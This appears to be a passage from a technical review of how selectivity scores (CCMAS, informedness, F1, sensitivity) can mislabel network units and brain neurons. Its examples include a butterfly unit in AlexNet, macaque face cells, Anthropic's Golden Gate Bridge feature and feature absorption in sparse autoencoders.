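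For half of the unit's activations to be butterflies at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall fiftyfold, from 8% to about 0.16%. That would raise informedness only from 0.82 to 0.90. Because informedness doesn't depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing classes of different sizes, but it can't be used to infer what an activation probably means.

### Why the class-conditional mean misleads

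A CCMAS of 0.92 means that the unit's mean activation was 24 times as high for butterflies as for all other images. The mean for butterflies was 39.2, so the mean for other images must have been about 1.6. The unit was silent on 83% of all images, which lowers the second mean, but it still responded to more than 120,000 images of other things. Butterflies accounted for only about 4% of its total activation.

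Gale and colleagues constructed artificial cases to show how misleading CCMAS can be. In one, a unit responds to a single image from a class of 100 and to nothing else. The class mean is tiny, but the mean for everything else is zero, so CCMAS is 1. A unit that responds strongly to all 100 images and to nothing else gets the same score. In another, every class activates the unit strongly, but one class activates it by 0.1 more than the rest. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, CCMAS is 0.1/1.7, or 0.06, even though the unit separates the class perfectly. A baseline therefore lowers CCMAS, as it does lifetime sparseness.

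The index also fails to show that a unit prefers one class. Unit 0 in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%. Across the fc7 units, the average CCMAS was 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the second-highest class. With 1,000 classes, μ_¬A averages over 999 of them, so a strong response to a second class hardly changes it.

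Sparse features make these problems worse. Suppose a feature activates at random on 0.1% of tokens, always with strength 1, and we score it against 1,000 concepts with 100 tokens each. Each concept gets 0.1 activations on average, but about five of the 1,000 will get two or more by chance. For a concept with two activations, the mean activation is 0.02, against about 0.001 elsewhere, so CCMAS is 0.9. A feature unrelated to any concept would therefore get almost the same score as the butterfly unit. If it activated on only one token in the whole text, it would score 1, the maximum, for that token's concept.

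Even the class with the highest CCMAS can be wrong. For unit 183 in conv5, Gale and colleagues used a second network to generate images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. Volunteers saw dogs in these images, and the real photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's CCMAS was highest for "monitor".

Selectivity indices also disagree in networks other than AlexNet. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) applied four common measures of face selectivity to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One index, which requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other stimuli, classed up to 20% of single units as face-selective. Two of the other measures were significance tests, and the third scaled the difference in response by the spread of the responses. These three classed at most 3% of single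 units as face-selective. When Lado and Dobs pooled units that apply the same filter at different positions, the measure based on spread classed the largest share as face-selective, up to 35%.

### A part or texture without a label

The case against fc6.1199 depends on treating it as a Monarch butterfly detector. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarch photographs than in others. If that feature were an orange-and-black pattern, for instance, a fabric with that pattern would be a false alarm for "Monarch butterfly" but a hit for the pattern. A Monarch photographed with its wings out of view would be a miss only for the butterfly label. None of ImageNet's 1,000 category labels could reveal this.

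Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues, partly fills this gap. It uses 60,000 images in which people marked the location of over a thousand concepts, including parts, materials, colours and textures. For each unit and concept, it compares the area where the unit is active with the area where the concept appears. The score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, so nearly 96% of the total area can lie outside the overlap.

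Gale and colleagues tested the units with the highest such scores for "bus" in three networks. Buses activated these units more than other images did on average, but buses made up 0%, 27% and 53% of the images that activated them most strongly.

The unknown-feature explanation is reasonable, but "Monarch butterfly" would still be the wrong name for a pattern detector. To support the explanation, researchers would have to name the pattern, label a new set of images for it, and show that the unit's precision and recall are both high at the same threshold. Otherwise, any unit could be called a perfect detector of something nobody has labelled.

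Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use precision and recall to suggest what a neuron's right label might be. High precision with low recall may mean that the neuron represents something narrower than its label, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall may mean that it represents something broader, or several unrelated things. This method needs care because the same unit can fit both descriptions. The butterfly unit has high precision and low recall at a high threshold, but low precision and high recall at a low one.

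The result also depends on the comparison inputs, as in the bicycle example. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron for political content will pass as a politician neuron if the test compares politicians only with other people, and a neuron for people will pass if the test compares politicians with random words.

### Scoring rare concepts in language models

Many concepts in text are far rarer than Monarchs in ImageNet, so high informedness is even weaker evidence of high precision. If a concept occurs on one token in a million, a feature with an informedness of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% still has a precision below 1%.

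In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used two tests to check which of 18 indices can handle this problem, in both vision and language models. Each test starts with a concept that describes a unit well and makes the description worse, so a sound index should fall. The first test randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The second randomly adds labels until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad.

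Some indices stay high even when a unit matches its label poorly. If we take a perfect Monarch detector and delete half the Monarch labels, the unit is still active on every image that keeps the label. The other 620 or so Monarchs become false alarms, but they make up less than 0.1% of the unlabelled images. Informedness therefore stays at 0.999 and CCMAS at 0.998, although only half of the unit's activations now match the label. If we instead double the number of labels by adding them to random other images, precision among the top 60 images stays at 100%, although the unit now misses half of the labelled images.

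Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weaknesses in real networks. A rescaled version of informedness and the difference between class means, which is the numerator of CCMAS, both failed the test with deleted labels. Precision among the strongest inputs failed the test with added labels. (They call this index "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "precision" and "recall" are the reverse of the usage here.)

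Five indices passed both tests:

- The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.
- Intersection over union is the number of inputs with both the concept and an active unit, divided by the number with at least one of the two.
- The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision and recall across all thresholds.
- Correlation compares the unit's activations with the concept's labels and needs no threshold.
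- Cosine similarity does the same without first subtracting the averages, which makes it sensitive to a unit's average activation.

In both cases with the perfect Monarch detector, F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. For fc6.1199, F1 is only 0.09 at the top-60 threshold and 0.04 in the middle row of the table, so neither value would have suggested a butterfly detector.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each index picks out the correct label for units whose function they knew. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. F1 and rescaled informedness both scored 0.81, so failing one of the tests doesn't make an index useless. The difference between means scored 0.70, and precision among the strongest inputs scored 0.67.

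Correlation or the area under the precision–recall curve is a good first choice for a language-model feature. It also helps to report precision and recall separately, to show whether the label is too broad or too narrow. The sample of text matters too, since correlation failed the test with added labels when Oikarinen and colleagues drew half the inputs from those that activated the unit most.

### Recent uses of such indices

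*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) scores two neurons in the language model Pythia-6.9B that both respond to JavaScript. One is a "Rosetta neuron", meaning that it and a neuron in an independently trained model are each other's closest match in activity. For each neuron, the researchers ranked functions from a collection of code in several programming languages by activation, then took functions from the top until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the whole JavaScript portion. A perfect detector can reach full recall with this cutoff, but not with a fixed cutoff of 60 images.

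The Rosetta neuron recovered the JavaScript with an F1 of 0.98. The other neuron scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. Examples suggest that this other neuron responds more broadly to web-programming syntax and related languages. The Rosetta neuron's score is strong evidence that it separates JavaScript from other code. But the collection contained only code, and JavaScript was far more common in it than in ordinary text, so the neuron's precision on general text could be lower.

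Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for selective neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They used emergency-department records as the data and diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each neuron and concept, they computed the mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. They then computed the surprisal, −log p, where p is the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information for that concept. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

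This index avoids the problem with maypoles and chainsaws, because a neuron associated equally strongly with two concepts can't score above 0.5 for either. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells, and the best neuron–concept pair was statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks.

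However, surprisal is a rank, so it doesn't measure how strong an association is. With 2,304 neurons, the best neuron for any concept has a p of 1/2,304 and the maximum surprisal of 7.74, even if it is barely associated with that concept. One of the pairs that Knauer and Rodner report has this maximum surprisal but a selectivity of only 0.30 and a p-value of 1.00. Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts, since a shorter list tends to give higher scores.

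A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), replaced surprisal with mutual information, scaled to run from 0 to 1. To estimate the scores expected by chance, it shuffled the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's set intact, and recomputed the scores. This is a good safeguard against cases like the random feature with a CCMAS of 0.9, because shuffled labels would produce similar scores. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly associated with and selective for a concept.

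In the top results, concepts such as heart failure, obesity and depressive episodes replaced congenital malformations and transport accidents, which had supplied all the best pairs in the first paper. Knauer and colleagues had also switched to a newer version of TabPFN and dropped every diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A similar cutoff in a language-model study would remove many of the rare concepts that sparse autoencoder features are supposed to represent, unless the text sample was very large.

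## Face cells and the Golden Gate Bridge feature: does the name fit the whole response?

Some neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects, respond more strongly to faces than to other things. Neuroscientists call them face cells, and many of them lie in clusters called face patches. The name is based on comparing a cell's responses to two categories of picture. As with the Monarch butterfly unit, a cell could respond more strongly to faces because of something that faces have and most other objects lack, such as a pair of dark round spots. The same doubt applies to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge, because they based the name on the passages that activate the feature most.

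### How physiologists score a face cell

The usual face-selectivity index compares a cell's average response to faces with its average response to everything else:

FSI = (r_face − r_non-face) / (r_face + r_non-face)

This is CCMAS with only two classes. Many studies use a cutoff of 1/3, where the response to faces is twice the response to non-faces. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* tested cells with 16 faces and 80 objects and found that 90% of the cells in one face patch, ML, scored above 0.33. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, the average scores for ML in two monkeys were 0.63 and 0.64, which corresponds to a response about four and a half times as strong for faces.

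Some published averages are higher because of how researchers select cells. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports medians of 0.60 in ML and 0.92 in a second patch, but it counts only cells that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits, which excludes the less selective cells that could have lowered the medians.

A baseline lowers this index, as it does CCMAS. It has no effect on a second measure, d′, which divides the difference between the averages by the spread of the responses within each category:

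d′ = (mean for faces − mean for objects) / √(½(σ²_face + σ²_object))

Recent studies have used different d′ cutoffs for face cells. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, required a d′ above 1, while Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, accepted 0.2. If the responses have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a randomly chosen face evokes a stronger response than a randomly chosen object 76% of the time at a d′ of 1, but only 56% of the time at 0.2. A "face cell" in the second study may thus have only a slight preference for faces.

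### Predicting a preference for faces from other objects

Neither index shows why a cell prefers faces. Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* uses a hypothetical "tennis neuron" to illustrate two possible reasons for a preference. A neuron that represents the category of tennis would respond to a racket and a ball but not to a lemon, while one tuned to small, round, yellow things would respond to the ball and the lemon but not to the racket. A test that compares tennis balls with furniture would give both neurons a high score.

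A face cell's responses to other objects can show whether it detects faces as a category or is tuned to visual features. Its weak responses to clocks and shoes should have little to do with its preference for faces if it detects a category, whereas tuning to visual features should govern both and let those weak responses predict how much it prefers faces. In 2023, Kasper Vinken and colleagues found that responses to non-face objects did predict face selectivity.

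Sharma and colleagues, including Vinken, then used objects in which people see illusory faces. They recorded from 208 sites in central inferotemporal cortex and 163 in the anterior part, in eight macaques. The recording at each site picked up the spikes of several nearby cells. The monkeys saw 40 faces, 40 other objects, 100 objects with an illusory face, and 100 objects of the same kinds without one.

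Sites that preferred real faces also tended to prefer illusory ones, with correlations between the two d′ values of 0.70 in the central area and 0.61 in the anterior area. Despite these correlations, follow-up tests suggest that the sites are not face detectors. In a separate set of 200 illusory faces, human ratings of how easily the face could be seen explained about 0% of the variance in the responses of face-selective sites in the central area and 2% in the anterior area. When Sharma and colleagues cut the pictures into quadrants and shuffled them, the illusion weakened for human viewers, but the sites kept their preference. Most of this preference came from the quadrants containing the "eyes", which are ordinary object parts when seen alone. Tuning estimated only from objects with neither real nor illusory faces also predicted the preference.

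In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), an algorithm evolved synthetic images that strongly activated face cells, but people rated these images low in "faceness".

This evidence is strong for illusory faces and weaker for real ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that face cells respond less to a real face when it is upside down or scrambled into many small parts. A cell tuned only to isolated parts should be much less affected by their arrangement.

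### The reply from face patches

Shi and colleagues found a limit to how well a face cell's responses to objects predict its responses to faces. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects, and described each picture by 60 numbers derived from layer fc6 of AlexNet. For each cell, they fitted 60 weights, one per number, so that the weighted sum predicted the cell's response. These weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in which pictures evoke increasingly strong responses. If a cell has fixed tuning, fitting the weights on objects alone and on faces alone should give the same axis.

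Across 151 cells in ML, the object axes mostly pointed towards the region where faces lie, but the face axes pointed in many directions. An axis fitted to one category explained none of the variance in responses to the other. To check that this was not simply a failure to extrapolate from one kind of picture to another, Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis on face-selective units in AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction. In those units, the two axes were correlated.

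The timing of the responses helps explain the mismatch. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the face and object axes were aligned. Then the face axis changed, and in 62% of the ML cells it clearly reversed direction in the two main dimensions. The object axis did not change. Pictures of animal bodies without heads did not trigger the change, even though they drove the cells more strongly than some faces did. The later responses also carried more information about which face the monkey was seeing.

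These results are compatible with those of Vinken and colleagues. Because the object axes point towards faces, a cell's responses to objects can predict that it prefers faces, but not which faces it prefers, since that depends on tuning that appears only when a face is present. The name "face cell" therefore fits the late response better than the index alone could justify. A description in terms of general visual features is enough for the early response.

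Sharma and colleagues averaged responses over 150 milliseconds, which probably mixed the two phases. Shi and colleagues found that illusory faces triggered a weaker change than human faces did. One of them, Doris Tsao, said in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the change should occur whenever the animal sees the object as a face. No one has tested this yet, because it requires monkeys trained to report what they see. In the same article, Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the study, doubted that the change necessarily marks a shift from detecting faces to telling them apart. He suggested it could reflect conscious experience instead.

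A contrast between categories thus shows little more than which category gets the stronger average response. To justify a category name, researchers also need to test things outside the category that share its characteristics, and to examine how the response varies within the category. They should avoid averaging over conditions in which the tuning differs. A sparse autoencoder feature has no time course within a token, but it has strong and weak activations, and a single name usually has to cover both.

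### Rating the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues could compute precision by checking which characters a token contained. No such rule identifies every reference to a bridge, so Templeton and colleagues asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the feature's description matched the text on which it was active. The scale had four levels:

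| Rating | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |
| 2 | Loosely related to that text, or related to words close to it |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |

Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the feature's name for roughly 1,000 activations, and Templeton and colleagues checked some of the ratings by hand. Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. As the activations weakened, the ratings fell, and the text included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Ratings for three other features declined in the same way. The researchers had picked all four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so their names probably fit better than average.

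Calculating precision from the scale requires deciding which ratings count as hits. A passage about Alcatraz might get a 1 or a 2 for "Golden Gate Bridge", so it would be a false alarm if only a 3 counts but could be a hit if a 2 is enough. The share of each rating at each activation level is therefore more informative than an average rating.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several explanations for the weak activations, and they have different consequences for the name:

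- **Confidence.** The activation may reflect how sure the model is that the text concerns the bridge. The name would then be right, and weak activations should cluster in ambiguous passages, such as one that mentions a bridge and San Francisco but hasn't yet named it.
- **Related ideas.** The feature may respond most to the bridge and less to similar things. The name would then be too narrow, and weak activations should occur on unambiguous references to Alcatraz.
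- **Imperfect separation.** The autoencoder may not separate features cleanly, or directions that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another. Many weak activations would then be noise and should occur on unrelated text.

Templeton and colleagues add that the description itself may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations. They don't determine how much each explanation contributes.

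### The objection that most activations are about something else

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post from 2024, argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security. According to the published ratings, the feature's median activation is "irrelevant" to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough for the name to fit. It compares naming the feature after these strong activations to calling water "the drowning liquid".

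The estimate is rough, but the argument depends only on the median. If the typical activation is on text unrelated to the bridge, related landmarks can't be the main explanation for the weak activations, because text about them would score at least a 1. Noise or an inaccurate description is then a more likely explanation.

The way examples are displayed can hide the problem. The top 20 passages show only the strongest activations. Anthropic's feature browser also shows samples of weaker activations, but it takes them from evenly spaced intervals of strength. An interval near the maximum gets as much room on the page as one near zero, even if the lower interval contains a hundred times as many activations. The post proposes printing each interval's share of all activations beside it.

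Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that very weak activations are probably not very meaningful and that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can improve precision without making the reconstruction much worse. In a comment on the post, one reader suggests giving weak activations less weight by dividing the feature's total activation on bridge text by its total activation on all text.

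The choice of weights matters a great deal. Suppose a feature has 1,000 activations, of which 50 are strong and 950 weak. If 95% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones are on target, the hits number 47.5 + 190, or 237.5. The share on target is then:

| Weight of a strong activation relative to a weak one | Share on target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 83% |
| Weak activations ignored | 95% |

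If the strong activations are ten times as large as the weak ones, the second row is the commenter's measure. It corresponds to the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, since that length is proportional to the activation. The third row corresponds to the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction is otherwise exact, removing a feature adds a squared error of f²‖d‖², so an activation ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

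The defence is therefore sound for a single token but less certain for the whole feature. In the second row, each strong activation has ten times the weight, but there are so many weak ones that they still supply 66% of the total. In the third row, the weak activations supply only 16%. To find out which row is closer to the truth, researchers would have to remove the strong and weak activations separately and measure the change in the model's predictions.

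The right weighting also depends on the purpose. Researchers who steer a model by holding a feature far above its normal range can ignore what it does at low levels. For a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active, the relevant figure is the unweighted precision of 24%. Adding a threshold would raise the precision to 95%, but the monitor would miss 190 of the 237.5 on-target activations. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes the same point about using a "code error" feature to shut down an AI system, where a low threshold gives too many false alarms and a higher one misses some errors.

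### Automated interpretation

People can't label millions of features by hand, so in automated interpretation a language model describes them. For each feature, the model receives passages with the feature's activation marked on each token and describes what they have in common. A model then receives the description and new passages without the activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The closer its predictions are to the true activations, the better the description.

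Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both steps on 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, which also scored better on the four-level scale. The random sample is better evidence about typical features than the four selected examples, but it shows only that features are easier to describe than neurons.

Prediction is a stricter test than rating. The rater sees only text on which the feature is active, so it can't penalise a description for being too broad. "Text about places" would get few zeros for the bridge feature, and "text" would never be wrong. Someone who used "text about places" to predict activations would wrongly expect the feature to be active on text about Paris and Peru. But if the test passages all come from the feature's strongest activations, a description that fits only those can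 score well while leaving most of the activations unexplained.

A rater may also be too generous, since a model that knows the proposed description can often find some connection to it. To estimate this error, researchers can mix in passages that don't activate the feature, without telling the rater which they are. If the rater accepts 10% of those that have nothing to do with the bridge, it may also wrongly accept a similar share of the unrelated passages that activate the feature weakly.

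### Verbal descriptions of monkey neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar method to the visual cortex and added a test with newly made pictures. They used digital twins, the networks that predict a neuron's response to any image, for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. The procedure for each neuron had four steps:

1. The digital twin predicts the responses to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers take the 15 highest and, for non-sparse neurons, the 15 lowest.
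2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which has already written a detailed caption for each photograph, reads the captions and summarises what each group has in common.
3. It turns the summary into several prompts, from which an image generator makes new pictures.
4. The digital twin predicts the responses to the new pictures, after a search for the best rotation, size and position.

The instructions called for visual features and discouraged category names. For example, the model was supposed to describe a glossy, dark sphere with a bright highlight rather than "an eye". This precaution is sensible given the experience with face cells, because the name "eye" would imply that the neuron responds to closed eyes and not to glass marbles.

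A description passed if the neuron's best new picture reached an extreme part of its response range. Random photographs, put through the same search for rotation, size and position, served as the control:

| Area and predicted effect | Required percentile | Neurons passing with pictures made from the description | Neurons passing with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, strong response | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
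| V4, strong response | Above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | Below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, strong response | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | Below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The large gap in most rows is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons. The V1 results can also be checked against known answers, and the method recovered the edges and stripe widths that physiologists had long known to drive these cells. Its descriptions of suppression in V1 were much less successful. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse for such simple visual properties, or that one description can't cover the many ways a picture can fail to suit a cell.

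The main weakness is that no monkey saw the new pictures. The digital twins, the captioning model and the image generator were all trained on overlapping collections of photographs, so they may share errors. Shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because random photographs pass through the same twin. Lad and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the results may not extend to other kinds of images.

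The pass mark is also lenient, because the top 5% contains 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs, while the description is based on only the top 15 (0.001%). Only the best picture counts, so a description could pass even if most of the pictures that fit it failed to activate the neuron. The test shows that a description can lead to an effective picture, but it does not measure precision or explain responses in the middle of the range.

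A percentile cutoff over all tokens would be far too easy for a language-model feature to pass. Most features are inactive on more than 99% of tokens, so even their weakest activations would lie above the 99th percentile. A fairer cutoff would use percentiles of the non-zero activations, or a fraction of the maximum.

### Testing a description with near misses

A picture made from a description contains everything the description mentions. If a neuron responds to a picture of a glossy sphere against skin, it could be responding to the sphere, the highlight or the texture. To find out which, researchers need near misses, inputs that keep some of these properties and drop others.

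Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a feature that was active when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature was also active for the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active for the misspelling in ordinary English directions, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. Division by zero and invalid function inputs also activated it, although nothing was misspelled. Each test ruled out a description that fitted all the earlier examples, leaving "errors in code". For another feature, they compared functions that differed only in whether they added or multiplied two numbers. The feature was active only for addition, including when the function added by calling another function.

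These tests identify the concept far better than a list of top passages could. But they used a few chosen inputs, so they don't show how often the code-error feature is active on correct code, which someone designing a monitor would need to know.

Useful near misses for the bridge feature would include the Brooklyn Bridge, where the description "suspension bridges" predicts activity; Alcatraz, where "San Francisco landmarks" does; and the Golden Gate in Kyiv, a medieval city gate, where "the words *golden gate*" does. Templeton and colleagues found weak activations on similar bridges and on other San Francisco landmarks, which suggests that the first two descriptions are each partly right. A better description might give an order, with the Golden Gate Bridge first and similar bridges and nearby landmarks well below it. Researchers could test that order by comparing predicted and measured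 strengths on new passages drawn from the whole range of activation, including zero.

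## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

Someone who reads only the passages that activate a feature can't tell whether it is silent on other text that fits its label just as well. In the illustrative counts for the Arabic-script feature, 390 of the 998,877 silent tokens are misses, so someone reading silent tokens at random would find about one miss in every 2,600.

ImageNet's labels let researchers count the butterfly unit's misses. Ordinary text has no such labels, so researchers need another way to find passages where a feature should have been active.

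### A rule for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues identified Arabic-script tokens with a rule that doesn't depend on whether the feature is active. Arabic, Farsi and Urdu draw their characters from known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The researchers used these blocks to estimate how likely each token is in Arabic script, and counted it as Arabic if it was more likely there than in the data as a whole.

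Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the rule. For a rare concept and a feature that is either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of the product of precision and recall. With a precision of 81%, recall would therefore be about 68%. This estimate is rough because the real feature's activations vary in strength.

Some of the misses followed a pattern. In a random sample of text, the feature was silent on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When the model split an Arabic character into two tokens, the main feature was typically active only on the last one, while a third feature was active on the first. The dictionary still represented the script at these points, but anyone checking only the main feature would have missed it.

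Rules can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues' rule for DNA sequences missed those that contained spaces or punctuation, although the DNA feature was active on them. Counting these as false alarms would wrongly attribute the rule's errors to the feature. Most concepts have no usable rule. Bricken and colleagues give the example of text about fantasy games, and a rule for "deception" would be even harder to write.

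### Having a language model write the test

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, replaced the rule with a language model that writes new examples. They tested each feature in four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate the feature, and keep 15 of them: the 10 strongest and 5 others, chosen with a preference for stronger activations. Cut each one down to the activating token and the 10 tokens on either side.
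2. Show these to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new passages that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run 10 new passages through the original model and check whether the feature is active.
4. Divide the number of passages that activate it by the total. The result is the feature's sensitivity score.

The prompt to GPT-4.1-mini never includes a description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Leaving it out also means that a bad description can't cause a low score.

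The main test used a dictionary of about 1 million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 remained after filtering, and 1,347 of those were highly interpretable, meaning they scored at least 0.9 in automated interpretation. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

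Luck may explain some of the 82, because each score rests on only ten passages. A feature that is active on 80% of such passages in the long run has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is below one in 10,000, so the 23 are much harder to explain by luck. Some passages were also poor tests. Eight highly interpretable features scored zero, and for three of them the cause may be that the new passages began with the word meant to activate the feature, leaving no context before it.

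Tian and colleagues then checked whether the passages that failed to activate a feature really resembled those that did. Annotators saw several activating passages and one new text, without knowing where the new text came from:

| Source of the new text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activates this feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
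| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

This is good evidence that irrelevant passages did not cause most of the failures. However, the check included only 24 real texts, so the 83% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. One of the three researchers also helped with the annotation, although the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

Texts that look alike to people may still differ in a way that affects how the model processes them. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on some strings in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, and silent on others. They could see no rule behind this until they decoded the strings and found that the feature responded to those containing ordinary text. If such a feature were labeled "base64", a test like that of Tian and colleagues might give it a low score even if it was active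 every time its true concept appeared. The score would still be a fair warning to anyone relying on the label, which would be too broad.

A high score is less informative about the label because the new passages imitate the old ones. If every activating example of a "harmful requests" feature concerns weapons, the new passages will too, and the feature could score 1.0 without activating on any request about fraud. Measuring the label's recall requires examples collected or written from the label itself, by someone who hasn't seen what activates the feature.

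### Features and cells left out of the analysis

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, the average ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder, and in Gemma Scope the trend remained after they adjusted for how often features are active.

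These averages cover only features that passed two filters. A feature needed at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. At least 90% of its examples also still had to activate it after being shortened, since a feature that needs a long context would otherwise fail every test because of the missing context. The filters excluded 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

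The excluded features could greatly change the average sensitivity. For the largest dictionaries, the average would be about 0.18 if every excluded feature had a sensitivity of 0, and 0.97 if every one had a sensitivity of 1. For the smaller dictionaries, the range is 0.46 to 0.97. Sensitivity declined with dictionary size at several cutoffs for the shortened examples, so the choice of 90% did not cause the decline. But the comparison includes only about half of the features in the smaller dictionaries and a fifth of those in the largest, and the features most likely to be missing are the rare, specific ones that are the main reason for building a large dictionary.

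Physiologists face a similar problem when they analyse only cells that respond to their stimuli. Leaving out a cell that never fires is practical, because it has no measurable tuning and its lifetime sparseness is undefined (zero divided by zero). But an average over responsive cells doesn't describe the whole population. If Hromádka and colleagues had dropped the half of their neurons that did not respond to tones, the auditory cortex would have looked far more responsive to tones than it is. Many electrodes exclude silent cells before the analysis, because they detect a cell only by its spikes.

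Selecting cells and scoring them on the same responses adds another bias. Some cells are selected because noise raised their responses to the preferred stimuli, and the same noise then raises their selectivity scores. Physiologists can avoid this by selecting cells on half of the trials and scoring them on the other half. Tian and colleagues likewise select features on real text and score them on new text. But both steps use short passages, so features that depend on long contexts remain untested.

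### How a general feature goes silent

Some misses come from the way sparse autoencoders learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where spelling determines exactly when a feature should be active. One feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary was active on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but silent on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. They call this feature absorption, because the narrower feature represents the first letter of "short" in place of the general one.

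The training loss makes this profitable. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. The token "short" then produces the activity s + w. The autoencoder can represent it with two separate features, one for s and one for w, or with a single feature whose direction is s + w. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the sparsity penalty, which takes the length of each direction into account, differs:

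| Token | Activity | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | s | λ | λ |
| "short" | s + w | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The single direction s + w has length √2, so absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ every time "short" occurs. This requires the general feature to switch off on that word, which its encoder can do by projecting the activity onto s − w. The projection is 1 on other S-words and (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Training a sparse autoencoder that limits the number of active features also favors absorption, because absorption uses one active feature instead of two.

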